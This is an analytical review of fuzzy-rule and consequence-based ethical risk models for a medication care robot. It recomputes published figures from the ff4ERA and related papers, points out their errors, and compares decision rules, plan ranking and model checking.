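Izquierdo and Izquierdo note that people tend to read "if X is high, then Y is high" as a logical implication, so that Y must be high to at least the same degree as X. Mamdani inference does not guarantee this. A patient with a temperature of 10 satisfies the condition of PH-1 completely, but her risk level of 83.3% belongs to "high" only to degree (83.3 − 50) / 50 = 0.67. Izquierdo and Izquierdo consider the method very useful for building a function out of expert rules, but unsuitable for working out what a set of rules logically implies. A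 designer of the care robot can reasonably use it to produce a risk level, as long as somebody tests the result and doesn't just read the rules.

### How trust in a rule enters the calculation

In the 2025 model, Dyoub and Lisi calculate the truth of a conclusion from the weakest condition and the rule's certainty factor:

truth of conclusion = min(truth of the conditions) × certainty factor

If "or" connects the conditions, the maximum replaces the minimum. Suppose the patient's severity is high to degree 0.6 and her mental condition is bad to degree 0.5. The rule from both conditions to high risk has a factor of 0.90, so "the risk is high" is true to degree 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The decision rule from high risk to trying again now also has a factor of 0.90, so the action's degree is 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405.

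Each additional rule in the chain with a factor below 1 lowers the result. If two rules in a row each have a factor of 0.8, the conclusion's degree of truth cannot exceed 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the patient fits the conditions perfectly. A third such rule lowers the maximum to 0.51. A designer who splits one step into two for clarity will therefore make the conclusion appear less certain, although the medical knowledge behind it hasn't changed. If the hospital requires a degree of at least 0.7 before the robot acts, a chain with two such rules can never meet that requirement.

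In the 2025 medication model, the ceilings also differ between actions:

| Risk level and action | Factors | Highest possible degree |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk, accept** | 0.80 × 0.80 | 0.64 |
| **Medium risk, try again later** | 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.49 |
| **High risk, try again now** | 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the robot picks the action with the highest degree, it favours asking again at once. For example, a patient may fully meet the conditions for medium risk but meet those for high risk only to degree 0.61. "Try again later" then gets 0.49 and "try again now" gets 0.61 × 0.81 = 0.494, so the robot tries again now. This happens because the experts in the example are most confident about the high-risk rules, and multiplying by that confidence raises the degree for "try again now". Dyoub and Lisi don't defend this preference as an ethical position.

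*ff4ERA* handles certainty differently. According to the text, a low certainty factor weakens a rule's effect when the program combines the rules, but the worked example combines them at full strength. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi calculate the certainty of the result separately, for use in a later score. For high physical harm, they use the experts' degrees of belief in the three conditions of PH-1 and get max(0.62, 0.34, 0.79) × 0.8 = 0.632. The membership degrees in the table above would have given 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60.

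Applying the factor inside the combination step would have changed little here. PH-1 would fire at 0.60 instead of 0.75, and the risk level would fall from 82.5% to 81.4%. Even if the experts had almost no faith in the rule and gave it a factor of 0.1, the level would be 75.9%, because the shape would be flatter but still cover the same part of the scale. This is a good reason to report certainty as a separate figure, as the example does.

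Dyoub and Lisi's papers contain two calculations. In one, the program combines shapes and takes a centroid. In the other, it passes degrees of truth directly from rule to rule through a fuzzy Petri net, a graph of the propositions and rules, without computing a centroid. For a patient who fits the high-risk conditions perfectly, the Petri net gives "the risk is high" a degree of 0.90. If the robot instead computed a centroid with the triangles of *ff4ERA* and translated the number back into words, the degree would be 0.67, so a successful test of one calculation does not show that the other is right.

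### Worse health, lower risk

A risk model for patients should at least never assign a lower risk because a patient's condition has worsened. Two of the published versions break this requirement, for different reasons.

The rules in the 2024 model wrongly lower a severely ill patient's risk from very high to high when her mental condition worsens from average to bad. Dyoub and Lisi state the rules both as sentences and as a table, and the drop appears in both, so it is unlikely to be a misprint. Fuzzy inference doesn't correct the error. When the patient's mental condition lies between average and bad, both rules fire, and her risk level falls gradually from very high to high as she becomes more depressed. This gradual change may make the error harder to notice in the output.

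In *ff4ERA*, Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi raised the patient's severity from 1 to 10, kept her other ratings at their original values, and found that the risk score first dipped and then rose. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and this fault appears only when the rules combine. The table shows the dip in the risk level, recomputed from the published functions.

| Severity | PH-3 (low) | PH-2 (medium) | PH-1 (high) | Risk level |
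|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 | 65.9% |
| **4** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 61.6% |
| **5** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 68.5% |
| **8** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 82.5% |

A robot instructed to step in above 65% would step in for the patient with severity 3 but not for the one with severity 4.

The dip occurs between severities 3 and 4, when PH-2 starts to fire alongside PH-1. PH-2 adds a block of area around 50, below the previous centroid of 65.9, so the centroid moves down. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi call the dip an expected consequence of overlapping triangles and rule certainties. They say that only the low rule contributes at low severities, the medium rule dominates in the middle, and the high rule takes over at the top. The recomputed figures don't support this explanation, because the patient's temperature of 9 makes PH-1 fire at 0.75 at every severity in the table.

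They suggest three ways to remove the dip: narrow the "medium" set, shift the "high" set to the left, or reduce the certainty of the medium rule. None of them works well in this example. Narrowing "medium" severity from 3–7 to 4–6 makes the dip shallower, but the level still falls to about 64%. Shifting "high" severity to the left has no effect at severity 4 as long as the set still peaks at 10, because the temperature already makes PH-1 fire more strongly than severity could. Reducing the certainty of the medium rule changes nothing, because certainty factors aren't used to calculate the level.

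The dip occurs because PH-2 and PH-3 do not use temperature or blood pressure, so they still contribute a moderate or low risk when the patient has a dangerous fever. A designer could remove the dip by switching both rules off whenever either reading is high, but a strict switch would bring back the kind of sharp cutoff that fuzzy terms are supposed to avoid.

One of the paper's criteria for a sound model is monotonicity, which means that a small increase in any input should increase the score. The model does not meet this criterion for severity. The abstract calls the model's behaviour "mostly monotonic", but the conclusion states that the model satisfies the criterion.

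Tidier rules would not guarantee monotonicity. Van Broekhoven and De Baets (2009), in *Only Smooth Rule Bases Can Generate Monotone Mamdani–Assilian Models Under Center-of-Gravity Defuzzification*, showed that a model can have properly ordered terms and rules that describe a monotone system and still produce an output that is not monotone. Whether the output is monotone also depends on the mathematical operators and the shapes of the output sets. In the 2025 medication model, the risk in the rule table never falls as either rating worsens, but the computed percentage needs to be checked separately.

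### A clear refusal with no risk level

Rules can also fail to produce any number. *ff4ERA* has five rules for the violation of the patient's autonomy (AV), which use her competence, the robot's insistence and the clarity of her refusal:

- **AV-1:** Competence(high) ∧ Insistence(high) → AV(high)
- **AV-2:** Insistence(medium) ∧ Clarity(unclear) → AV(low)
- **AV-3:** Competence(medium) ∧ Insistence(low) → AV(low)
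- **AV-4:** Competence(low) ∨ Clarity(unclear) → AV(low)
- **AV-5:** Competence(medium) ∧ Insistence(medium) → AV(medium)

In the paper's example, competence is 4, insistence 7 and clarity 3. Recomputing the risk level from the functions gives a centroid of 19.4%, with only rule AV-4 firing, at 0.50. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi report 25%. That figure also doesn't match the combined degrees they list, 0 for low, 0.25 for medium and 0.50 for high, which would put the level at about 70%.

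Suppose a patient of middling competence (5) refuses as clearly as possible (10) while the robot insists as hard as it can (10). Her competence is medium to degree 1, and low and high to degree 0. AV-1 doesn't fire because it requires high competence. AV-2, AV-3 and AV-5 require medium or low insistence, and AV-4 requires low competence or an unclear refusal. All five rules have a strength of 0, so the combined output has no area and the centroid formula divides zero by zero. The model therefore gives no risk level for a case in which many people would be seriously worried about the patient's autonomy.

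If her competence is 4.9, AV-4 fires very weakly and the autonomy risk is 24.7%. At 5.1, AV-1 fires very weakly and the risk is 75.2%. A difference of 0.2 in one rating therefore moves the result by about 50 percentage points, with an undefined value in between. Fuzzy sets are meant to prevent such jumps, but they can do so only if the rules for neighbouring terms overlap.

The physical-harm rules also have a gap. If the patient's severity is 2, her mental state 4, and her blood pressure and temperature both 3, no rule fires, so the model can't output a low risk level. If her temperature rises to 6.1, PH-1 fires at 0.025 and the risk level jumps to 75.3%.

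Izquierdo and Izquierdo mention that designers can handle inputs that fire no rule by setting a default output, changing the fuzzy sets, or adding rules. A default is the easiest to program, but choosing its value here amounts to a moral decision. A default of 0% would make the robot treat maximum insistence as harmless, while a high default would make it back off whenever the designers had forgotten a case.

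An additional rule at least makes the decision explicit. If medium competence and high insistence led to a medium violation, the level would be 50% at competence 5, about 49% at 4.9 and about 51% at 5.1. The experts would still have to decide whether "medium" fairly describes what the robot is doing to her.

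## How several kinds of harm are weighed together

A single risk level can't express the conflict between the patient's health and her autonomy. In *ff4ERA*, Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi therefore give physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust an ethical risk score each:

ethical risk score = risk level × certainty × importance weight

The fuzzy rules supply the risk level and the certainty. The weight is the importance of this kind of harm compared with the others, and the three weights add up to 1. The published example gives these scores:

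| Harm | Risk level | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| **Violation of autonomy** | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| **Loss of trust** | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The trust loss level is high mainly because the patient is slow to respond. One rule treats a frustrated tone or a long response time as a sign of high trust loss, and this patient is calm but has a response time of 8 out of 10.

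Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi rank the scores rather than adding them together, and conclude that preventing physical harm should be the priority. They suggest that the robot could use the scores to decide whether to repeat its recommendation, alert a caregiver, put the matter off or, if justified, override the refusal. However, the example ends with the ranking and sets no threshold for any of these actions.

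### Comparing harms two at a time

The weights come from a version of the analytic hierarchy process, which, according to *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (2025), Saaty designed in 1980. An expert may find it easier to say which of two harms matters more, and by how much, than to give trust a weight of 0.145. The method calculates the weights from such pairwise comparisons alone. It is also used with fuzzy rules outside machine ethics. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) combines Mamdani rules with weights from geometric means to rank threats.

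In the fuzzy version, the expert answers in words, and each phrase stands for three numbers: a lowest, a middle and a highest value. "Equal importance" is (1, 1, 1), "moderate" is (2, 3, 4), "strong" is (4, 5, 6), "very strong" is (6, 7, 8) and "extreme" is (8, 9, 10). Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi assume a single expert, who considers physical harm moderately more important than autonomy, autonomy moderately more important than trust, and physical harm strongly more important than trust. The opposite comparisons are the reciprocals, in reverse order:

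| | Physical harm | Autonomy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | (4, 5, 6) |
| **Autonomy** | (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| **Trust** | (1/6, 1/5, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) | (1, 1, 1) |

The next step is to take the geometric mean of each row by multiplying its three entries and taking the cube root. For autonomy, the middle values give (1/3 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1 and the highest values give (1/2 × 1 × 4)^(1/3) = 1.26. The paper has 1.15 and 1.58 instead. Its means for trust are also too high, while those for physical harm are correct.

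Normalisation then turns the means into shares of the total by dividing each lowest value by the sum of the highest values, each middle value by the sum of the middle values, and each highest value by the sum of the lowest values. The final weight is the average of the three results, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

| Harm | Published means | Recomputed means | Published weight | Recomputed weight |
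|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | 2.00, 2.47, 2.88 | 2.00, 2.47, 2.88 | 0.573 | 0.63 |
| **Autonomy** | 0.79, 1.15, 1.58 | 0.79, 1.00, 1.26 | 0.282 | 0.26 |
| **Trust** | 0.40, 0.57, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.41, 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.11 |

The preprint's submission history lists only the version of 28 July 2025, so there is no corrected version to compare.

The method has a further problem when there is more than one expert, because Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi combine the experts' answers with an arithmetic mean. Suppose one doctor considers physical harm moderately more important than autonomy, with a middle value of 3, and another thinks the opposite, with a middle value of 1/3. The average is (3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1.67, so physical harm comes out ahead. If the designers had entered the comparison as autonomy against physical harm, autonomy would have come out ahead by the same amount. A geometric mean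 avoids this by giving √(3 × 1/3) = 1, which correctly treats the two as equally important when the experts' judgments cancel out.

### Was the expert inconsistent?

Pairwise comparisons can contradict each other. If physical harm is 3 times as important as autonomy, and autonomy is 3 times as important as trust, physical harm should be 9 times as important as trust. The expert in the example put it at 5. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are across the whole matrix:

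consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

Here n is the number of harms and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of middle values. λ equals n if the comparisons agree perfectly and exceeds n otherwise. To estimate λ, one multiplies the matrix by the weights, divides each result by the corresponding weight and averages the quotients. The random index is the average consistency index of matrices filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three harms. By convention, a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable.

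Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi report λ = 3.80 and a ratio of 0.69, which would make the expert's judgements more than two-thirds as inconsistent as random answers. They conclude that the judgements may need revision, but use the weights anyway. The ratio is wrong, mainly because of a multiplication error. For physical harm, 0.573 + 3 × 0.282 + 5 × 0.145 is 2.144, but the paper gives 2.274, and the other two rows are also too high. Correct multiplication with the published weights gives a ratio of 0.12. With the recomputed weights, λ is 3.04 and the ratio is 0.03, well within the limit.

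A hospital that trusted the published ratio would therefore ask its expert to revise coherent answers. But a low ratio isn't evidence that the answers are right, because the ratio would be the same if the expert reversed every comparison, so that trust mattered most and physical harm least.

### Which harm comes second

After the corrections, physical harm still ranks far above the other two harms, which swap places. The last column of the table also replaces the published risk levels with levels recomputed from the fuzzy rules: 82.5% for physical harm, 19.4% for autonomy and 59.8% for trust.

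| Harm | Published score | Corrected weights | Corrected weights and levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | 28.25 | 31.03 | 32.82 |
| **Violation of autonomy** | 4.57 | 4.26 | 3.32 |
| **Loss of trust** | 4.95 | 3.66 | 3.37 |

Correcting only the weights moves autonomy ahead of trust. Correcting the levels as well puts trust back ahead by 0.05 points, which is practically a tie. The example supports ranking physical harm first, because it would come first even if all three weights were equal, but it gives no good grounds for ranking autonomy and trust against each other.

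The weights also limit how much a violation of autonomy can count. Since the centroid never exceeds 83.3%, the autonomy score can't exceed 83.3 × 1 × 0.263 = 21.9, even with complete certainty. At the published certainty of 0.632, physical harm passes that score once its risk level reaches about 55%. Beyond that point, physical harm always outweighs the violation of autonomy, however much the robot pesters a fully competent patient. Some people would deny that autonomy may be traded against health at all, but even those who accept the trade might want to know about this limit.

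*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for rating language models in finance, addresses a similar problem. It combines seven ratings from 0 to 5 into a weighted total. For high-stakes regulated work, the recommended default is a total of at least 4.0 with no individual rating below 3, so that good ratings elsewhere can't make up for one critical failure. The care robot could have a comparable limit for each harm. For example, it might stop insisting whenever the autonomy risk exceeded 60%, however high the physical-harm score was.

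The comparisons are rather abstract. An expert who judges that "physical harm is moderately more important than autonomy" might be thinking of a headache or a heart attack, and of one extra reminder or forced treatment. Since the formula multiplies each weight by a percentage, the expert needs to compare a given increase in one risk level with the same increase in another. Every comparison in the matrix depends on an expert's judgement, although Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi say that the example produces its ranking "without manual weighting". The basis for the weights is still a moral opinion, but it is easier to inspect here than in MedEthEx, where Dyoub and Lisi found it unclear.

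### Should doubt make a harm count for less?

Multiplying by certainty has some advantages. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi want to keep the robot from committing itself too strongly on poor or incomplete information. If a loose sensor reports a dangerous fever, the robot should perhaps check the sensor before it argues with the patient, because a false alarm would put unjustified pressure on her. The formula is also easy to audit, because a nurse who is surprised by a score can see whether the level, the certainty or the weight is responsible. And if certainty were the probability that the estimated level is right, and the risk were zero whenever the estimate was wrong, the product of level and certainty would be the expected level of risk.

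That last assumption is hard to accept. When experts don't know how dangerous a missed dose is, the danger may be greater or smaller than they estimate. Suppose the medicine is new, and their certainty about physical harm falls from 0.632 to 0.05. With the corrected weights, the score for physical harm drops from 31.03 to 2.46 and ranks last, even though the estimated risk is still 78%. A precautionary approach would instead treat ignorance about a grave harm as a reason for care.

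For autonomy, the multiplication goes wrong in another way. The rule behind the 0.648 concludes that the violation of autonomy is *low*, so the figure measures confidence that the robot is doing little wrong. As a result, the more certain the experts are that the patient's autonomy is safe, the higher the robot rates the risk to it. If they were completely certain, the autonomy score would rise from 4.26 to 6.58, and if they had almost no confidence, it would fall towards zero.

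One possible repair is to treat the uncertain part as the worst case:

cautious level = certainty × risk level + (1 − certainty) × 100

The cautious level is 86% for physical harm, 51% for autonomy and 82% for trust. Greater confidence that a risk is low now reduces the result, as it should. But the robot would raise an alarm about anything the experts hadn't studied, and the patient would get a lot of unnecessary attention. Showing the certainty beside the score, instead of multiplying the two, would at least leave that choice to a person.

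### What multiplication does to ratings

Safety engineers have argued for years about how to combine risk ratings. Much of the argument concerns risk matrices, which are tables with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a category such as "medium" in each cell. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, notes that these matrices are easy to use and intuitively appealing, and that people often defend them as the only approach available.

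*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can also put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. When severe events tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, a matrix can do worse than random guessing. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 is "medium" because one of its ratings is high, while a hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is "low". But if risk is likelihood times severity, the first has a risk of 0.09 and the second 0.14.

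*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from an American military standard rates the first leak as medium and the second as high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition that worried Cox. The "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The researchers produced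 a reversal only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without determining them.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to *ff4ERA*, which calculates a percentage instead of sorting each harm into a few boxes before ranking it. The part about ordinal scales, on which numbers show only order, still applies. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Krisper points out that multiplication is undefined on such scales, and criticises the widespread engineering practice of multiplying severity ratings from 1 to 10 by other factors, including one for how easily people can detect a fault. Easier detection lowers the resulting priority number without making the hazard less severe. Low certainty lowers the ethical risk score in much the same way.

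The risk levels depend on where the designers chose to place "low", "medium" and "high" on the scale, although expressing them as percentages makes them look more solid than ordinal ratings. If the designers had placed "low" slightly lower, the autonomy risk could have been 20% with the other two levels unchanged. The levels would keep the same order, but with the corrected weights the autonomy score would fall from 4.26 to 3.41, below the 3.66 for trust. The ranking therefore depends on a choice of scale that has no moral or medical meaning.

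Critics of matrices usually recommend real quantities instead of ratings. Krisper recommends value ranges and probability distributions, while *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases its warnings on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be. A hospital could do something like this for physical harm if it had records of what happened to similar patients who missed a dose, but autonomy and trust have no obvious unit. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists the difficulty of comparing risks with different kinds of consequences as a limitation of matrices, and better data about missed doses wouldn't remove that difficulty.

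### Five axioms

Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi set five conditions, which they call axioms, for a sound scoring method. They report that their model satisfies all five, but the published rules and figures fully support only one.

| Axiom | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotonicity** | A small increase in any input raises the score | Fails for severity |
| **Weight–influence consistency** | Equal changes in inputs alter the scores in proportion to the weights | Fails, because certainty also matters |
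| **Sub-evidence dominance** | A group of factors has more influence than any part of it | Holds only as "at least as much" |
| **Normalisation invariance** | Scaling all the weights equally and normalising again changes nothing | Holds for any weights |
| **Interaction non-negativity** | Increasing one factor never weakens the effect of another | Fails within the rules |

As described earlier, the score dips as severity rises, which violates the monotonicity axiom. The paper's evidence for this axiom is that the score rises linearly with the certainty factor, but any product rises linearly when one of its terms does.

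The second axiom is difficult to test as stated because the weights apply to the three harms, not to inputs such as temperature. It fails when applied to the risk levels. One extra percentage point of risk adds 0.632 × 0.573 = 0.362 to the published score for physical harm and 0.525 × 0.145 = 0.076 to the score for trust. The first increase is 4.8 times the second, but the weight for physical harm is only 4.0 times the weight for trust.

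The main physical-harm rule uses a maximum for "or", so only the strongest sign counts, which conflicts with the third and fifth axioms. In the paper's test, the experts' belief is 0.62 for high severity, 0.25 for high blood pressure and 0.75 for high temperature. Raising the belief in high severity from 0 to 0.62 changes nothing, because temperature is already stronger. If the belief in high temperature were 0, the same change would raise the certainty from 0.20 to 0.50. A fever therefore cancels the effect of severity, which the fifth axiom forbids. An error in the paper's table obscures this effect. The table lists a score of 26.68 even when the belief in high temperature is 0, but the score should then be about 22.2, because severity becomes the strongest condition.

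These failures don't necessarily make the model bad. A doctor may reasonably think that one dangerous sign is enough to make the risk high and that a second adds little. In that case, the axioms are the wrong ones. Designers who do want the axioms to hold need a different way to combine the signs.

### Testing the weights with random changes

Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi also ran a Monte Carlo test. They made 500 copies of the comparison matrix, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the comparisons, and recalculated the weights and scores. Physical harm kept the largest weight.

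Noise of this size can turn a 3 into a 3.2 or a 2.7, but it almost never shifts a judgement to the next phrase on the expert's scale. The test covers slight wavering by one expert but not serious disagreement between several. With the published levels and certainties, autonomy would overtake physical harm only if its weight were more than three times as large as that of physical harm, and trust only if its weight were about 1.4 times as large. An expert who put the patient's right to refuse first could conceivably assign such weights, but small random changes to this matrix could not produce them.

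The test does provide useful evidence about the arithmetic. According to the paper, the weight for physical harm averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. But in the five samples the paper prints, that weight ranges from 0.635 to 0.654, always more than three standard deviations above the average. These values are much closer to the recomputed weight of 0.63. Autonomy also scores higher than trust in all five samples.

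### Which inputs matter most

A Sobol analysis varies all the inputs at once and estimates how much of the variation in the output comes from each. The first-order index is the share that an input causes alone, and the total-order index adds its interactions with other inputs. For the physical-harm score, Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi let the four health ratings vary from 1 to 10, the certainty factor from 0.5 to 1.0 and the weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Their table lists these results:

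| Input | First-order | Total-order |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| **Mental state** | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| **Blood pressure** | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| **Temperature** | 0.104 | 0.262 |
| **Certainty factor** | 0.255 | 0.278 |
| **Weight** | 0.161 | 0.186 |

The paper's text and table report different results. The text describes weight as the most influential input, with a first-order index of 0.265 against 0.204 for certainty, and later states that the two together explain over 60% of the variance. In the table, certainty has the largest first-order index, severity has the largest total-order index, and the first-order indices for weight and certainty add up to only 42%.

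The formula makes the table's version more plausible than the text's. When independent inputs are multiplied, each input's first-order index is proportional to its variance divided by its squared mean. For the ranges used here, the index for certainty should be about 1.5 times the index for the weight. The ratio in the table is 1.6, while the text has the two in the wrong order.

Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi also take the gaps between total-order and first-order indices as proof that the interactions are positive. The gaps show that the inputs interact, but a variance-based index can't show whether one input strengthens or weakens another's effect.

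The low figures for mental state are more informative. The patient's state of mind hardly affects the physical-harm score, but in the 2025 medication model it can change the robot's action from accepting her refusal to trying again at once. The ranking of weight and certainty mostly reflects the ranges the designers chose to test. If they had varied the weight from 0.1 to 0.9, as it might vary among experts who strongly disagree about autonomy and health, weight would have ranked first.

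## Models that compare the risks of each possible action

In fEDM, the robot rates the patient's situation and looks up an action without estimating how each action would affect her. It may therefore ask her again immediately, even if that would upset her and could not change her mind. Other models in machine ethics list the available actions, predict the harm each could cause, and compare the predictions. Most come from work on small robots, drones and self-driving cars, but a care robot could use them if somebody supplied the predictions.

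### One refusal, three rules

Suppose the patient would take her tablet if the robot asked again. If the robot accepts her refusal, she misses the dose and may relapse. If it asks again in a few hours, the delay could still cause a milder relapse, and she may feel some pressure, which harms her autonomy and her trust. If it asks again immediately, there is no delay, but she is more likely to feel pressure, and to feel it more strongly. The table gives invented figures for these possibilities, with severity on a scale from 0 to 100. Expected harm is chance times severity, summed over both kinds of harm.

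| Action | Relapse | Pressure | Expected harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0.05 × 80 = 4.0 | None | 4.0 | 80 |
| **Try again later** | 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| **Try again now** | None | 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 | 6.0 | 20 |

A robot that minimises expected harm accepts the refusal, while one that minimises the worst possible harm, however unlikely, tries again now. A robot that caps the expected harm from relapse and from pressure at 3 each tries again later, because accepting the refusal exceeds the cap for relapse and trying again now exceeds the cap for pressure.

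All three rules work from the same predictions, so better data would not settle which one to use. The worst-case rule would still choose "try again now" even if the chance of a relapse were one in a million. The cap rule needs a fallback, because no action passes at a cap of 2. The severities, like the weights in *ff4ERA*, are also moral judgements, because somebody has to decide that a relapse is four times as bad as feeling strongly pushed.

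### Simulating each action

In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu built a "consequence engine", a component that simulates every action open to a robot before the robot moves. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment with the engine and restates the engine in formal notation. In the experiment, a small robot heads for a target and must avoid a hole, while another robot, standing in for a human, moves towards the hole. For each action, the engine scores the simulated outcome for both the robot and the human, giving 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, even if the two collide.

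The robot prevented the fall in every run with one "human". With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them.

The robot in these experiments picked the action with the best weighted sum of several measures, such as its distance from the target and the danger to each party. Dennis and colleagues replaced the sum with a strict order of priority. Their engine contains a list of actions, the simulated outcomes of each, a severity number for each type of outcome, and an order of precedence among those affected. For an action *a* and a group *h*, it calculates

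harm(*a*, *h*) = sum of the severity numbers of the outcomes that *a* would have for *h*

The engine keeps the actions that harm humans least. If several remain, it keeps those that harm robots least. No benefit to a robot can therefore make up for any harm to a human, and Dennis and colleagues admit that this is sometimes too strict. It might be acceptable for a robot to move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction, but their notation can't express that exception.

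Within a group, the engine does add harms together. With scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, three collisions total 12, so the engine would let one human fall into the hole to prevent three collisions. Designers who wanted a fall to outweigh any number of collisions would need to give it a separate priority level.

The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options. Its results also depend on which outcomes the simulator returns. In the medication case, the most likely outcome of each of the three actions is that nothing bad happens. If the simulator returned only the most likely outcome, all three would appear equally safe, and the robot would choose on other grounds, such as its next errand.

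Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulation can predict safety outcomes such as collisions but is not effective for establishing risks to free will and autonomy. It is therefore unsuitable for half of the care robot's risks in the table.

### Ranking plans by what they violate

A robot can compare actions without numbers if it has a list of the ethical concerns each one puts at risk. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues took this approach in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* with ETHAN, a programming language for the software agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows plans that comply with aviation rules. When those plans fail or none applies, it gets new ones from a planner, which labels each with the concerns it might violate. Each concern is ranked for the current phase of flight, with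 higher ranks for more serious violations.

To compare two plans, the agent looks at the most serious concern each would violate. The plan whose worst violation has the lower rank is more ethical. If the worst violations tie, the agent works down the ranks until one plan has fewer violations than the other. (The printed definition compares the second plan's violations with each other instead of with the first plan's, evidently a slip.)

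In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and to the runway lights (2). Turning right risks damage to the aircraft (1) and a collision with a person (3). Continuing straight on risks a collision with a manned aircraft (4). The agent turns left. But the code printed for this example reverses the four ranks, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. An agent that applied the definition to those ranks would go straight on.

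The ranking ignores the probability and severity of harm. A plan with a tiny chance of hurting someone counts the same as one that almost certainly would, if the planner gives both the same label. In the medication case, accepting risks a relapse, trying again now risks pressure, and trying again later risks both. If relapse ranks higher, the robot tries again now, and if pressure ranks higher, it accepts. It never tries again later, because that option carries both risks and each of the others carries only one. Yet trying again later makes relapse milder and less likely than accepting does, and pressure milder and less likely than trying again now does.

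A more recent approach lets rules refer to expected outcomes. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent can set aside actions that break a moral constraint and compare the rest by how well they are likely to fulfil a duty, such as rescuing someone. Any threshold for fulfilling the duty appears in the rule, where people can see it. A "moral judge", whose feedback guides the agent, decides whether expected outcomes should count.

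### What model checking proves

Dennis and her co-authors used model checking to prove properties of their ethical agents' behaviour. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. It examines what the running program does, unlike structural checks on fuzzy rules, which test the rules for faults.

To check the consequence engine, Dennis and colleagues replaced the physical arena with a grid of 25 squares. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that each human never fell in if the robot believed that she was in danger and that it had a safe path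 to her.

That last result is partly an accident of the grid's layout. If both humans are in danger at once, the robot should be able to save only one. But whenever this happened, the hole blocked the way to the second human, so the property required nothing of the robot. A separate probability calculation showed that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.719, mainly because the robot always began by moving to the far corner.

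Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without any arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and a robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible sets of outcomes, for 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in all. The checker proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action does too.

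Dennis and colleagues checked ETHAN on a scenario in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Aviation rules require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then tries turning left, which breaks the rule, and finally returns to base, which risks a collision. They let each plan succeed or fail in every possible order. They proved four properties which together mean that, if the chosen plan violates a concern, every other available plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

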